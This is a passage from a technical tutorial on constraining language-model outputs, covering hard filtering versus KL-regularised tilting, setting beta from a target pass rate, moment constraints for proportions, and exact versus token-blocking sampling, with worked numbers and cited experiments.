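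Likewise, a topic's share of the filtered model's output is its old share multiplied by the topic's acceptance rate and divided by Z. Suppose that 5% of a base model's stories take place in a prison, and that 60% of the prison stories but only 4% of the others contain a curse. The overall acceptance rate Z is then 0.932, and the share of prison stories falls from 5% to 0.05 × 0.4/0.932 ≈ 2.1%. The rule isn't about prisons, but it removes more than half of the stories set in them, and nobody curses in those that remain. If the prompt asks for a prison story, the output is still a prison story, but the filter still allows only those without a curse.

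Filtering therefore causes "no degeneration" in the sense that it doesn't favour some allowed texts over others. But it discards whole texts, not just the curses in them, so the output can differ from the base model's in other ways too.

### Hard rules and soft penalties

One can also use the rule as a reward of 1 or 0 and tilt the base model towards it. Allowed outputs then have their weight multiplied by exp(1/β), and the share of forbidden outputs is

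(1 − Z) / (1 − Z + Z · exp(1/β)).

As β falls towards 0, this share vanishes and the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model. Dymetman set out in May 2026 in what sense it does so, in a theorem with four parts:

1. The tilted probability of each single output approaches p*(y).
2. The *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities, falls to 0.
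3. KL(p*‖tilted) falls to 0.
4. KL(tilted‖p*) is infinite at every β above 0.

Dymetman credits the convergence of single probabilities and of total variation to Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, and describes the convergence of KL(p*‖tilted) as apparently new. The total variation distance turns out to equal the share of forbidden outputs, and KL(p*‖tilted) equals log(1 + exp(−1/β) · (1 − Z)/Z). For the five replies, these come to:

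| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forbidden replies | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |
| KL(p*‖tilted) | 0.313 | 0.127 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |
| KL(tilted‖p*) | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

At β = 0.1, a user would see a banned word about once in 22,000 replies, but KL(tilted‖p*) is still infinite. It stays infinite however rare D becomes, because the tilted distribution can still produce D and p* gives it probability zero. KL(p*‖tilted) averages only over outputs of the filtered model, which never produces D. For A, B and C, p* is larger than the tilted probability by the same factor, slightly above 1. The divergence is the logarithm of that factor, which approaches zero as D becomes rarer.

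For a model with full support, KL(π‖p*) is infinite even when the model's outputs are almost the same as those of p*. This is a problem for training, because minimising the divergence cannot favour a nearly perfect model over a terrible one. KL(p*‖π) does not have this problem.

The limit also breaks the tie between compliant distributions, which all have the same average reward. With the KL penalty included, the filtered model scores 1 − 0.69β and a model that always gives A scores 1 − 2.30β. The filtered model scores higher at every β above 0, but the difference is only 0.016 at β = 0.01, and the scores are equal at β = 0.

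Lowering β toward 0 gives the filtered model only if all allowed outputs share the highest reward. Dymetman shows that, in general, the limit as β approaches 0 is the base model restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. With the graded rewards of 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0, lowering β toward 0 removes D and E, but also B and C.

Hard filtering is suitable when the rule rarely misclassifies outputs and violations are unacceptable. A soft penalty does less harm when the rule is unreliable, because the model can still produce a text that the rule wrongly forbids. Formally, the filtered model is the extreme case of a soft penalty, with a reward of 0 for allowed outputs and minus infinity for forbidden ones. β then has no effect, so there is no penalty strength to set.

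### Writing the rule

Any function that returns 1 or 0 for a finished text can serve as v. Khalifa and colleagues used three kinds, which checked for a single word, for at least one word from a list on a topic such as kitchens or politics, or for a class such as "very positive" or "clickbait" according to a trained classifier. All three required something to be present, and swapping the 1 and the 0 would ban it instead.

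Even a ban on one word requires deciding what counts as a match. Searching for the letters "hell" anywhere in the text also rejects "shell" and "hello", so an assistant that says "hello" in most replies would have most of them rejected. Matching only whole words avoids this but allows "hellish". Converting the text to lower case, removing accents and replacing digits with the letters they resemble catches more disguised spellings but also causes more accidental matches.

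Filtering makes a violation more probable if the rule misses it. Suppose reply E spells the banned word with a zero in place of an "o" and the list lacks that spelling. E now counts as allowed, Z rises to 0.75, and E's probability goes up from 0.25 to 0.33. This happens because filtering shares D's probability among all the replies that pass, including E.

The rule should check the decoded text, not the token sequence. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the number of ways to split a text into tokens grows exponentially with its length. A tokenizer may always split "sampler" into "sam" and "pler", but a model can also produce "sa", "mp" and "ler", which a reader sees as the same word. Models train on the standard split, so it holds most of a text's probability. Much of the rest belongs to sequences that differ from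 the standard one only by a single token broken in two. A rule that looks for the standard tokens of a banned word misses the word when it is split any other way.

One can convert a rule about characters into a rule about tokens. Pohl and colleagues describe a construction that starts from a character pattern written as an automaton (a simple machine that reads a string and accepts or rejects it). They combine this automaton with a second machine that maps each string of characters to all the token sequences that spell it. The result accepts exactly the token sequences whose decoded text fits the pattern.

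### Classifiers and verifiers

Properties such as insult or clickbait have no word list, so developers use a classifier that scores each text and set a threshold. Suppose that 2% of a base model's texts are insulting, and that at some threshold the classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The share of texts that pass is then Z = 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.933, and the insulting share of the output falls from 2% to 0.002/0.933, or about 0.2%. However, about 73% of the texts removed are not insulting.

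A stricter threshold might catch 99% of insults and wrongly flag 20% of harmless texts. The insulting share falls to about 0.03%, but a fifth of the harmless texts now have probability zero. The harm depends on which texts these are. If the errors are spread evenly across topics and styles, the mix stays the same. If they fall mostly on one dialect, or on discussions of insults, those texts largely disappear, and no choice of β restores them.

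Classifier mistakes do far more damage when the rule requires something rare. Suppose that one text in 10,000 has the wanted property, and that the classifier accepts all of these but also mistakenly accepts one in 1,000 of the others. There are about ten wrong acceptances for every correct one, so 91% of the filtered model's outputs lack the property, even though the classifier labels about 99.9% of texts correctly. It is therefore worth reading a sample of the accepted texts before relying on such a rule.

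A threshold also treats texts with nearly equal scores very differently. With a cut-off of 0.5, a text scoring 0.49 keeps its full weight and one scoring 0.51 gets none. If the scores are trustworthy probabilities, one can instead multiply a(y) by the probability that the text is acceptable, so a text that is 99% likely to be insulting keeps 1% of its weight. This is equivalent to using the log-probability reward of Hubinger and colleagues at β = 1.

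A *verifier* checks an answer against a formal standard. Kruszewski and colleagues used Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. Their rule takes the last block of Lean code in a response and returns 1 if Lean accepts it as a correct proof. Whether an answer is correct depends on the question, so the rule becomes v(x, y) and the acceptance rate becomes Z(x). This kind of rule makes few mistakes about proofs, but it checks only the code block. Two responses with the same valid proof both pass, even if the explanation before the proof is sensible in one and nonsense in the other. The filtered model produces these two responses in the same proportions as the base model.

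### Several rules, and rules with rewards

Multiplying several rules together imposes them all at once, since the product is 1 only when every factor is 1. Filtering by one rule and then filtering the result by another gives the same distribution as applying both together, so the order doesn't matter. Khalifa and colleagues prove this for a wider class of constraints, so one can add a rule later without working out the target from the beginning.

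Acceptance rates multiply only if one measures each new rule on texts that passed the earlier ones. Suppose that replies must also be shorter than 20 words, and that only A, D and E are. The banned-word rule accepts 50% of replies. A is the only short reply among these and makes up 20% of them, so the joint rate is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The length rule alone accepts 60% of all replies, so multiplying the two separate rates would wrongly give 0.30. The minimum KL divergences add up in the same way, with 0.69 for the banned-word rule and 1.61 for the length rule applied after it, or 2.30 in total.

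A rule can also be combined with a reward:

p(y) = a(y) · v(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is now the sum of these products and no longer the acceptance rate. With the graded rewards and β = 1, A gets 0.65, B 0.19 and C 0.16. One reaches the same numbers by filtering the tilted distribution or by tilting the filtered model. Among all distributions that obey the rule, this one has the highest average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The earlier proof carries over with p* as the base model, because for compliant distributions the divergence from a and the divergence from p* differ only by a constant.

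Raising β brings the target closer to the filtered model, and lowering it concentrates the target on A, but D and E have zero probability either way. If the rule is instead a penalty subtracted from the reward, β also affects how often replies break the rule. With a five-point penalty, D and E make up 0.1% of the target at β = 1. Raising β to 4 to get more varied replies would put banned words in 16% of them.

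### Prompts with no allowed output

If every possible output breaks the rule, Z is zero and the target doesn't exist, because the formula divides zero by zero. This happens when two rules contradict each other, or when the prompt is a request for a formal proof of a false statement. Khalifa and colleagues' general result therefore assumes that at least one distribution satisfies all the constraints. A soft penalty hides the problem, because when every output has a reward of 0, the tilted distribution is the base model and the system keeps producing forbidden text.

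In practice, it is hard to distinguish a prompt with no allowed output from one with very few. Even at an acceptance rate of 50%, four samples will all fail 6% of the time, and after 128 failures, a rate of 2% is still plausible. Kruszewski and colleagues avoided most of these cases by training on problems selected to be solvable. They estimated Z(x) from four responses per problem, with a minimum of 0.0001 to prevent division by zero. If a problem's true acceptance rate is below that minimum, correct responses get less weight than under the exact target. Using 128 samples instead of four brought no clear advantage in their experiments.

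In a deployed system, the rule can accept a fixed reply such as "I can't help with that," so that an allowed output always exists. Filtering keeps the ratio between this reply's probability and that of the other allowed outputs the same as in the base model. If the base model gives the reply a probability of 0.001 and all other allowed outputs together 0.00001, the filtered model refuses 99% of the time. On an ordinary prompt, where most outputs are allowed, the reply is about as rare as in the base model.

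## Setting the strength, and asking for proportions

Developers can tell little from β alone about what a user will see. They usually start from the result they want, such as 90% of answers passing the tests, or half of a set of generated biographies being about women. Either target determines how strongly to tilt the base model, and they can calculate the tilt from samples of its outputs.

### From a pass rate to β

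Take a reward of 1 for allowed outputs and 0 for forbidden ones. Write A₁ for the acceptance rate, because Z now stands for the tilted distribution's normalising constant. The algebra is simpler with λ = 1/β, which grows as the reward counts for more. The share of allowed outputs in the target, called its *validity* μ, is one minus the share of forbidden outputs from the section on hard rules:

μ = A₁e^λ / (1 − A₁ + A₁e^λ).

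Dividing μ by 1 − μ removes the denominator and gives the odds that an output passes:

μ/(1 − μ) = e^λ · A₁/(1 − A₁).

Taking logarithms gives the strength needed for any validity:

λ = log( μ/(1 − μ) ) − log( A₁/(1 − A₁) ), and β = 1/λ.

For example, if a base model's outputs are valid 10% of the time, the odds of a valid output are 1 to 9. Raising validity to 90% means raising the odds to 9 to 1. The tilt has to multiply the odds by 81, so λ = log 81 ≈ 4.39 and β ≈ 0.23.

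The tilt also moves the target away from the base model. It multiplies the probability of every allowed output by μ/A₁ and that of every forbidden output by (1 − μ)/(1 − A₁). Averaging the logarithms of these factors gives the KL divergence from the base model:

κ(μ) = μ log(μ/A₁) + (1 − μ) log( (1 − μ)/(1 − A₁) ).

| Acceptance rate A₁ | β for 90% validity | β for 99% validity | KL cost of 90% | KL cost of 100% |
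|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 90% | no tilt | 0.42 | 0 | 0.11 |

The last column is the filtered model's divergence, −log A₁. If the base model already exceeds the requested validity, λ is negative and using it would make the model break the rule more often, so one leaves the base model unchanged.

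Dymetman, who derives these formulas, also shows that no other distribution reaches the same validity with a lower KL divergence. This helps to catch measurement errors. If a base model passes 10% of the time and somebody reports a trained version that passes 90% with a KL divergence of 1.2, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

The slope of the divergence curve at any μ is λ. With an acceptance rate of 10%, one more percentage point of validity adds about 0.044 to the divergence at 90% validity and 0.068 at 99%. Conversely, β is the rate at which average reward increases per unit of added divergence at the tilted distribution.

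### One β, many prompts

The same β produces very different targets depending on the base model's acceptance rate. At β ≈ 0.23, the target's validity is 7.5% for an acceptance rate of 0.1%, 45% for 1%, 90% for 10% and 98.8% for 50%. If a team keeps this β when it replaces a base model that passes 10% of the time with one that passes 50%, it unintentionally sets a stricter target. Dymetman therefore recommends fixing μ and calculating β from it for each base model.

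Prompts within a single project differ in the same way. Suppose half of the problems are hard and the base model solves them 1% of the time, while the other half are easy and it solves them 90% of the time. Putting the overall acceptance rate of 45.5% into the formula for 90% validity gives β ≈ 0.42. At that strength, validity is 9.8% on the hard problems and 99% on the easy ones, an average of only 54%. The formula holds for each prompt separately, so applying it to the average acceptance rate does not give the average validity.

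There are two ways to correct this. The first is to set a separate β for each prompt so that every problem reaches 90% validity, which takes β ≈ 0.15 for the hard problems and no tilt for the easy ones. The average KL divergence is then 1.91. The second is to find the single β at which validity averages 90% over all prompts. This β is about 0.17, and it gives 80% validity on the hard problems and almost 100% on the easy ones, with an average KL divergence of 1.65. A single β always gives the lowest average KL divergence for a given average validity, because it trades KL divergence for reward at the same rate on every prompt. Separate values make sense when each prompt has to meet the standard, for instance because each belongs to a different customer.

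### Estimating the acceptance rate

Finding A₁ requires only the base model and the checker. Dymetman suggests running the checker on a batch of base-model samples and calculating β from the share that pass. With k passes in n samples, the standard error of the estimated log odds is about √(1/k + 1/(n − k)), and any error in the log odds causes an error of the same size in λ.

With 100 passes in 1,000 samples, the standard error is 0.11, and a target meant to have 90% validity will probably have between 88% and 92%. With 10 passes in 100 samples, the range is 82% to 95%. Ten passes in 1,000 samples are hardly better, at 83% to 94%, because when passes are rare, precision depends mostly on the number of passes. About a hundred passes are enough for most purposes, but at an acceptance rate of one in 10,000, getting that many takes about a million samples.

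If no sample passes, the formula can't give a value for β, but we can still estimate an upper limit. With no passes in 1,000 samples, the acceptance rate is probably below 0.3%, so 90% validity requires a β below about 0.125.

### Graded rewards

When the reward takes many values, no simple formula links β to the average reward. One can still find β by reweighting samples. Draw N outputs from the base model and score them, and let r_j be the reward of the j-th output. The tilted distribution favours this output by a factor proportional to

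w_j = exp(r_j/β),

so the weighted average Σ w_j r_j / Σ w_j estimates the average reward under the target. The same samples serve for every β, and trying another value requires no new text. The average reward always rises as β falls, so exactly one β gives the wanted average, and repeatedly halving an interval will find it. The KL cost is λ times the average reward, minus the logarithm of the average weight.

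For the support assistant's five replies, with rewards of 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0, an average reward of 2.5 requires β ≈ 0.69 and gives a KL divergence of 1.33 nats from the original model. No β above zero can give an average of 3, because only reply A earns that much and the other replies keep some probability.

Reweighting becomes unreliable when a few samples carry nearly all the weight. The usual warning sign is the *effective sample size*, (Σ w_j)² / Σ w_j². It equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. Suppose that rewards under the base model follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that one has drawn 10,000 samples:

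| Wanted rise in average reward | β | KL cost | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 183 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 4.5 | about 1 |

For a rise of 3, the estimate depends on whichever sample happened to score highest. A weighted average can't exceed the highest reward in the batch, so at small β the method underestimates the target's average reward. One then has to draw many more samples or accept a weaker tilt.

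A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee that the estimate is right. Suppose the garbled sixth reply has a base probability of one in a billion and the faulty scorer gives it a reward of 30. At β = 1, this string has 99.97% of the target's probability, but a million samples would almost certainly not include it. The estimate would look sound but describe the wrong distribution. Capping the reward at 5 prevents this by making the string's share of the target negligible.

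### Asking for proportions

A tilt can meet a request that half of all biographies be about women, which no checker could enforce by accepting or rejecting individual texts. The reward is 1 for biographies of women and 0 for all others, and λ is set so that the "validity", here the share of biographies about women, is 50%. If the base model writes about women 7.4% of the time, the odds have to rise by a factor of 12.5, which requires λ ≈ 2.53 and gives a KL divergence from the base model of 0.65.

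Khalifa and colleagues generalise this to any number of requests. Each request consists of a *feature* φᵢ(y), which is a number computed from the text, and the average μ̄ᵢ it should have over all outputs. For example, φ₁ could be 1 if a text is about sports and φ₂ could be 1 if it mentions a woman, where each is 0 otherwise. Requiring averages of 1 and 0.5 means every text is about sports and half mention a woman. A required average is called a *moment constraint*, and a hard rule is the special case where a yes-or-no feature must average 1.

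Many distributions can satisfy the same constraints. Half of the biographies could be one text about Marie Curie, repeated word for word. Khalifa and colleagues therefore choose the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the base model among all those that satisfy the constraints. Their theorem, which restates results by Csiszár and Shields from 2004, says that if at least one distribution satisfies the constraints, there is exactly one closest to the base model. It has the form

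p(y) = a(y) · 1[y possible] · exp( λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λ_kφ_k(y) ) / Z.

The middle factor is 0 for outputs that no distribution satisfying the constraints could produce, such as a text about cooking when every text must be about sports, and 1 for all others. Varying the λs gives a set of distributions called an *exponential family*. The tilted distribution belongs to such a family, with the reward as its only feature and λ = 1/β. Choosing β is therefore the same as fixing the average reward and finding the closest distribution that has it.

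The proof of uniqueness is short when every output is possible. The logarithm of p(y)/a(y) is then a weighted sum of the features minus log Z. Its average depends only on the averages of the features, so it is the same for every distribution c that satisfies the constraints. Under p, this average is KL(p‖a). It follows that

KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a).

Any c other than p has a positive KL(c‖p), so it is further from the base model than p is.

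Suppose we forbid the banned words in the five-reply example and want half of the model's replies to begin with "Sorry", as A and D do. The filtered model gives A 0.20, B 0.44 and C 0.36. Raising A to 0.5 multiplies its odds by 4, so λ = log 4 ≈ 1.39. B and C fall to 0.275 and 0.225, which keeps their ratio the same as in the base model. When the categories don't overlap, sampling from the target is the same as choosing a category with the requested probability and then writing as the base model would within that category.

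A constraint on the overall average does not control the proportions within subgroups. If the only constraint is that half of all biographies be about women, the target distribution multiplies the odds of a woman by 12.5 in every profession. A profession in which the base model writes about women 20% of the time rises to 76%, and one with 2% rises to 20%. The overall share can therefore be 50% while few professions are near 50%. An even split among engineers requires a separate constraint.

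### Fitting the strengths

With several constraints, Khalifa and colleagues find the λs by the same reweighting as for a graded reward:

1. Draw a large number of texts from the base model and compute every feature for each of them.
2. Give each text the weight exp(λ₁φ₁ + … + λ_kφ_k), with the λs still unknown.
3. Write the weighted average of each feature as a function of the λs.
4. Adjust the λs by gradient descent to reduce the squared distance between these averages and the requested ones.

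If 148 of 2,000 sampled biographies are about women, their weighted share is one half when 148 · e^λ = 1,852, which again gives λ ≈ 2.53. Reweighting can't raise the share of a feature that never appears in the sample, so rare features need large samples here too.

As with hard rules, one can add a constraint later, but all the λs then have to be fitted together. Khalifa and colleagues write that the earlier λs can be reused directly, but they are only a starting point for the search. Suppose that 10% of biographies are about women and 20% about scientists, but only 5% of the scientists are women. Raising the share of women to 50% requires λ₁ = log 9. If one then raises the share of scientists to 40% without changing λ₁, the share of women falls to about 45%, because the added scientists are mostly men.

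### Biographies from GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues tried this in 2020 on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. They fitted a target for each request and then trained a model towards it by reducing the forward KL divergence. The six tests combined proportions with hard rules:

| Requested | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Women 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Art 40%, science 40%, business 10%, sports 10% | 10.9%, 1.5%, 10.9%, 19.5% | 31.6%, 20.1%, 10.2%, 11.9% |
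| Sports 100%, women 50% | 17.5%, 7.4% | 92.9%, 31.9% |
| Art 100%, women 50% | 11.4%, 7.4% | 88.6%, 36.6% |
| Business 100%, women 50% | 10.1%, 7.4% | 82.4%, 37.7% |
| Science 100%, women 50% | 1.2%, 7.4% | 74.7%, 28.8% |

Almost every share moved most of the way to the requested value, but every increase fell short. Among the four tests that required a single profession, the rarer the profession was in the base model, the larger the shortfall.

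In the test with four professions, the requested shares add up to 100%, so meeting them would leave no biographies from other professions, unless a biography can count under two professions. Other professions made up at least 57% of the base model's biographies and still made up at least 26% after training.

The exact target meets every request by definition, so the shortfall must arise between that target and the trained model. A small part of it may come from fitting the λs. Khalifa and colleagues stopped the search once the squared distance fell below 0.01, so a target meant to have 50% women could have had as few as 40%. The trained model's 36.7% is lower still. Its 20.1% for science is 20 points below the request, and the fitting error could account for at most 10 of those points.

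Another experiment with GPT-2 avoids the fitting step. Khalifa and colleagues drew a million texts from the model, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing". These are exact samples from the filtered model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 4,100 of them and held back 500 for validation. When the model predicted the held-back texts best, only 56% of the texts it generated contained the word. The share rose further only as the model began to memorise its training examples. This points to the model and its training as the source of the difficulty, though 4,100 examples are few, and more might have helped.

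### Proportions on newer models

The simplest method today would be to state the proportions in the prompt. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It asked them repeatedly for a person's gender, race or sentiment in 39 occupations and measured the average gap between requested and observed shares. When the target was an even gender split in US occupations, stating the percentages reduced the gap from 0.36 to 0.24 for Llama-3.1-8B but increased it from 0.31 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B. Each answer comes from a separate run with no record of the others, so the model would have to convert a percentage in the prompt into a probability for its next words.

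*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better text in each of many pairs, did worse. On even gender targets, it produced a gap of 0.50 in all four models, which means that every answer for a given occupation named the same gender. Jiang and colleagues instead add a marker token for each attribute value. They train the model to produce these tokens in the requested proportions and, with a second loss, to write text that fits the token. This follows the structure of the target for non-overlapping categories, where one draws the category first and then the text.

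The gap for even gender splits fell to between 0.05 and 0.10, and ordinary fine-tuning on examples in the right proportions did about as well. The marker tokens helped more when the targets came from labour statistics and differed by occupation. For Qwen2.5-7B and US occupations, the gap was 0.09 with marker tokens and 0.25 with ordinary fine-tuning.

These successes came with short answers. When Jiang and colleagues asked for stories about a day in the life of someone such as a nurse, the gap for even gender splits stayed between 0.31 and 0.38, about the same as without training. They suggest that the model's associations between gender and occupation become harder to override in longer texts. The method did improve the balance of sentiment in stories.

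Reinforcement learning can also aim at proportions if the reward depends on a whole batch of outputs. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to spread its solutions to mathematics problems over five human languages, and its programs over five programming languages. The prompts didn't mention a language. For each problem, the method draws 16 solutions, counts the languages and rewards solutions in the underrepresented ones. In the simplest version, the reward is the requested share minus the observed share. Suppose each language should have 20%, but 12 of the 16 solutions are in English and one is in French. Each English solution then gets −0.55 and the French one gets +0.14. Another version divides the requested share by the observed one and subtracts 1, which gives −0.73 and +2.2 and so favors the rare language much more strongly. The method adds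 a separate reward for correct answers.

On mathematics, the results were close to an even split among the five languages. The typical error was no larger than if the shares had been roughly 28%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 12%. A target of one third for each of three languages and zero for the other two was harder to match, and the simplest reward produced the largest errors on it. Training for correctness alone had shifted the model mostly to Chinese on one set of mathematics problems, to Spanish on another, and back to Python for programs.

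Matching the proportions lowered the share of correct answers by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with training for correctness alone. Some loss is unavoidable when the target requires fewer programs in Python and C++, the model's strongest languages. Kulkarni and colleagues could not tell how much of the loss came from the change of language and how much from worse performance within each language, because the model also chose which language to use for each problem.

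In some runs, a requested language fell below 2% of solutions. At 2%, a language is missing from about 72% of batches of 16. When a whole batch is in one language, every solution gets the same reward for proportions. The training algorithm subtracts the batch average, so that reward becomes zero and nothing brings the missing language back. Kulkarni and colleagues had first trained the model on examples in all five languages, because it otherwise wrote almost only English and Python, but this did not always prevent a language from becoming this rare.

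## Sampling from the target without retraining the model

Sampling from a target without retraining the base model requires extra computation for each output. For a hard rule, the simplest method is *rejection sampling*, which draws complete texts from the base model until one satisfies the rule. This gives exact samples from the filtered model and takes 1/Z draws on average, where Z is the acceptance rate. If half of the base model's texts satisfy the rule, each output takes two draws on average.

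Small risks per token add up over a long text. If each token has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, a text of 1,000 tokens passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, so getting one that passes takes about 23,000 draws on average. At 0.1% per token, it takes fewer than three. Checking during generation and stopping at the first violation saves computation without changing the distribution of accepted texts. In the 1% case, the average draft ends after about 100 tokens, which reduces the expected total from 23 million tokens to 2.3 million.

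Real formats can also have low acceptance rates. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write test scripts for the SQLite database. Only 2 of 500 scripts fitted their grammar (a formal description of which strings are valid).

Rejection sampling also works for a tilted distribution if the reward has a known upper limit r_max. The sampler accepts each draw y with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), as the inspector did in the section on rewards. For the support assistant's five replies, each accepted reply takes 5.6 draws on average at β = 1 and about 10 at β = 0.25, where nearly every accepted reply is A. The limit should be as low as possible, because a higher one requires more draws without changing the distribution. At β = 1, setting r_max to 10 when no reply scores above 3 multiplies the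 number of draws by e⁷ ≈ 1,100.

### Blocking forbidden tokens

Most systems that need valid output use a faster method, *token blocking*, usually called constrained decoding or masking. At each step, it checks every possible next token, sets the probability of any that would break the rule to zero, and rescales the rest. It needs only one draft. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source tools Outlines and XGrammar and OpenAI's commercial service all work this way.

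However, token blocking does not sample from the filtered model. Suppose a text begins with X or Y, each with probability 0.5. The banned word follows X 90% of the time and Y 10% of the time. Otherwise the text continues harmlessly.

| Text | Base model | Filtered model | Token blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then harmless | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Y, then harmless | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Either, then the banned word | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

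Both openings are allowed, so blocking leaves the probability of each at 0.5. It takes effect only at the next token, after the opening is fixed. Rejection sampling would discard most drafts that begin with X.

In general, let α be the total probability that the base model gives to the permitted tokens at one step. Blocking divides by α at every step, so an allowed text of T tokens gets probability

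a(y) / (α₁ · α₂ · … · α_T).

The filtered model divides the probability of every allowed text by the same Z, but blocking uses a divisor that depends on the path. The divisor is 0.1 for the text that begins with X and 0.9 for the one that begins with Y, so blocking gives the largest boost to texts whose paths were most likely to break the rule. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) shows that the KL divergence of blocking from the base model is the average, over blocking's outputs, of the sum of log(1/α). In the example this is 1.20, compared with log 2 ≈ 0.69 for the filtered model.

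The distortion can be severe even if the base model gives every string the same probability. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) considers five-digit binary strings in which a first digit of 0 must be followed only by zeros, while a first digit of 1 can be followed by anything. Each of the 17 allowed strings should have probability 1/17, but blocking leaves the first digit equally likely to be 0 or 1, so 00000 comes up half the time.

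Pohl and colleagues measured the effect in Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models by blocking every token that would not spell a given text. They ranked 1,000 ways of splitting the text into tokens by probability, once with blocking and once without. The average rank correlation was between 0.58 and 0.80, so blocking often reversed which of two token sequences was more likely.

Blocking also can't guarantee a valid text within a limited length. A model that writes JSON, a common data format with nested brackets, can keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens. Dang and colleagues prevent this by also blocking tokens that leave no valid way to finish in the remaining space. This guarantees validity but still distorts the distribution.

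### The exact next-token rule

Blocking a token depends only on whether it can still lead to an allowed text, but the filtered model's next-token probabilities also depend on how likely the base model is to produce an allowed text after that token. The same formula works for rewards if we replace that probability with an average weight. The target gives each finished text y a weight w(y), which is v(y) for a hard rule, exp(r(y)/β) for a reward, or the product of the two when both apply. Let W(s) be the average of this weight over the base model's random completions of the text so far, s. When s is empty, W(s) is Z.

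The texts that begin with s have total base probability a(s) and average weight W(s), so their share of the target is a(s) · W(s)/Z. Dividing this share for s followed by token t by the share for s gives the next-token rule:

p(t|s) = a(t|s) · W(st)/W(s).

The target thus multiplies the base probability by the ratio of the new expected future weight to the old one. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves this rule for hard constraints and identifies it as a case of *Doob's h-transform*, a standard way of conditioning a random process on a later event. In the example, W is 0.5 at the start, 0.1 after X and 0.9 after Y, so X gets probability 0.5 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.1, the correct value.

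The next example uses a reward, with the five replies at β = 1, and again assumes that A and D begin with "Sorry". The average weight after "Sorry" is (0.10 · e³ + 0.25)/0.35 ≈ 6.45, and at the start it is Z ≈ 3.60. Because A has a high reward, the probability of "Sorry" rises from 0.35 to 0.35 × 6.45/3.60 ≈ 0.63, whereas filtering lowered it to 0.20.

W averages exp(r/β), not the reward. If one prefix always leads to a reward of 1.5 and another leads to 3 or 0 with equal probability, their average rewards are the same, but at β = 1 their weights W are about 4.5 and 10.5. A scorer trained to predict the average final reward would score both prefixes equally and so give the second too little probability.

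### Why there is no general shortcut

The exact rule needs W for every candidate token, and each W is an average over far too many continuations to enumerate. Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that computing Z exactly can be *#P-hard*, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Nobody knows an efficient way to do that, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

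The proof turns a formula with m yes-or-no variables into a language model. The model first writes m random digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, which represent an assignment of the variables. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model ends the text immediately. Otherwise, it writes one more symbol first. The rule requires the text to have exactly m + 1 tokens, counting the end marker. Z is then the number of solutions divided by 2^m, so computing Z would also give the number of solutions. The rule is easy to check, so the difficulty of computing Z comes entirely from the model.

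The theorem assumes that the model is part of the problem's input, has a compact description, and has next-token probabilities that can be computed exactly and quickly. It concerns the worst case over all such models. It doesn't show that conditioning an ordinary language model on a JSON format is hard, nor does it rule out good approximations. It also doesn't apply to rejection sampling, which never computes Z but can need many draws. If a formula with 30 variables has one solution, rejection sampling needs about a billion draws to find it.

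Exact sampling remains easy when the only requirement is that a text begin with certain words, because the model can start generating after them. It is also efficient when a finite automaton can check the rule and the model's next token depends only on a bounded summary of the past, such as the last two tokens.

*Diffusion language models*, which fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right, are an intermediate case. Within one step, such a model chooses each position's token independently. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives a method for sampling these choices exactly, subject to any rule that an automaton can check. On a test of function calls (structured requests to other software), the method raised the accuracy of Dream-7B with random sampling from 22% to 69% and added less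 than 5% to the running time. But it applies the rule to each step separately, so the finished texts don't follow the filtered model's distribution, which the paper calls intractable to sample from exactly.

### Learning from failed drafts

Plain rejection sampling can make the same mistake thousands of times. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, avoid this with a method called CARS, which still gives exact samples:

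1. Draw a text from the base model, leaving out everything already known to be invalid.
2. At each position in the draft, find all next tokens that could not lead to an allowed text, and store these dead ends in a tree of prefixes.
3. Subtract the dead ends' probability from the prefixes that lead to them, so that later drafts avoid them.
4. Output the draft if it is allowed, discard it otherwise, and repeat.

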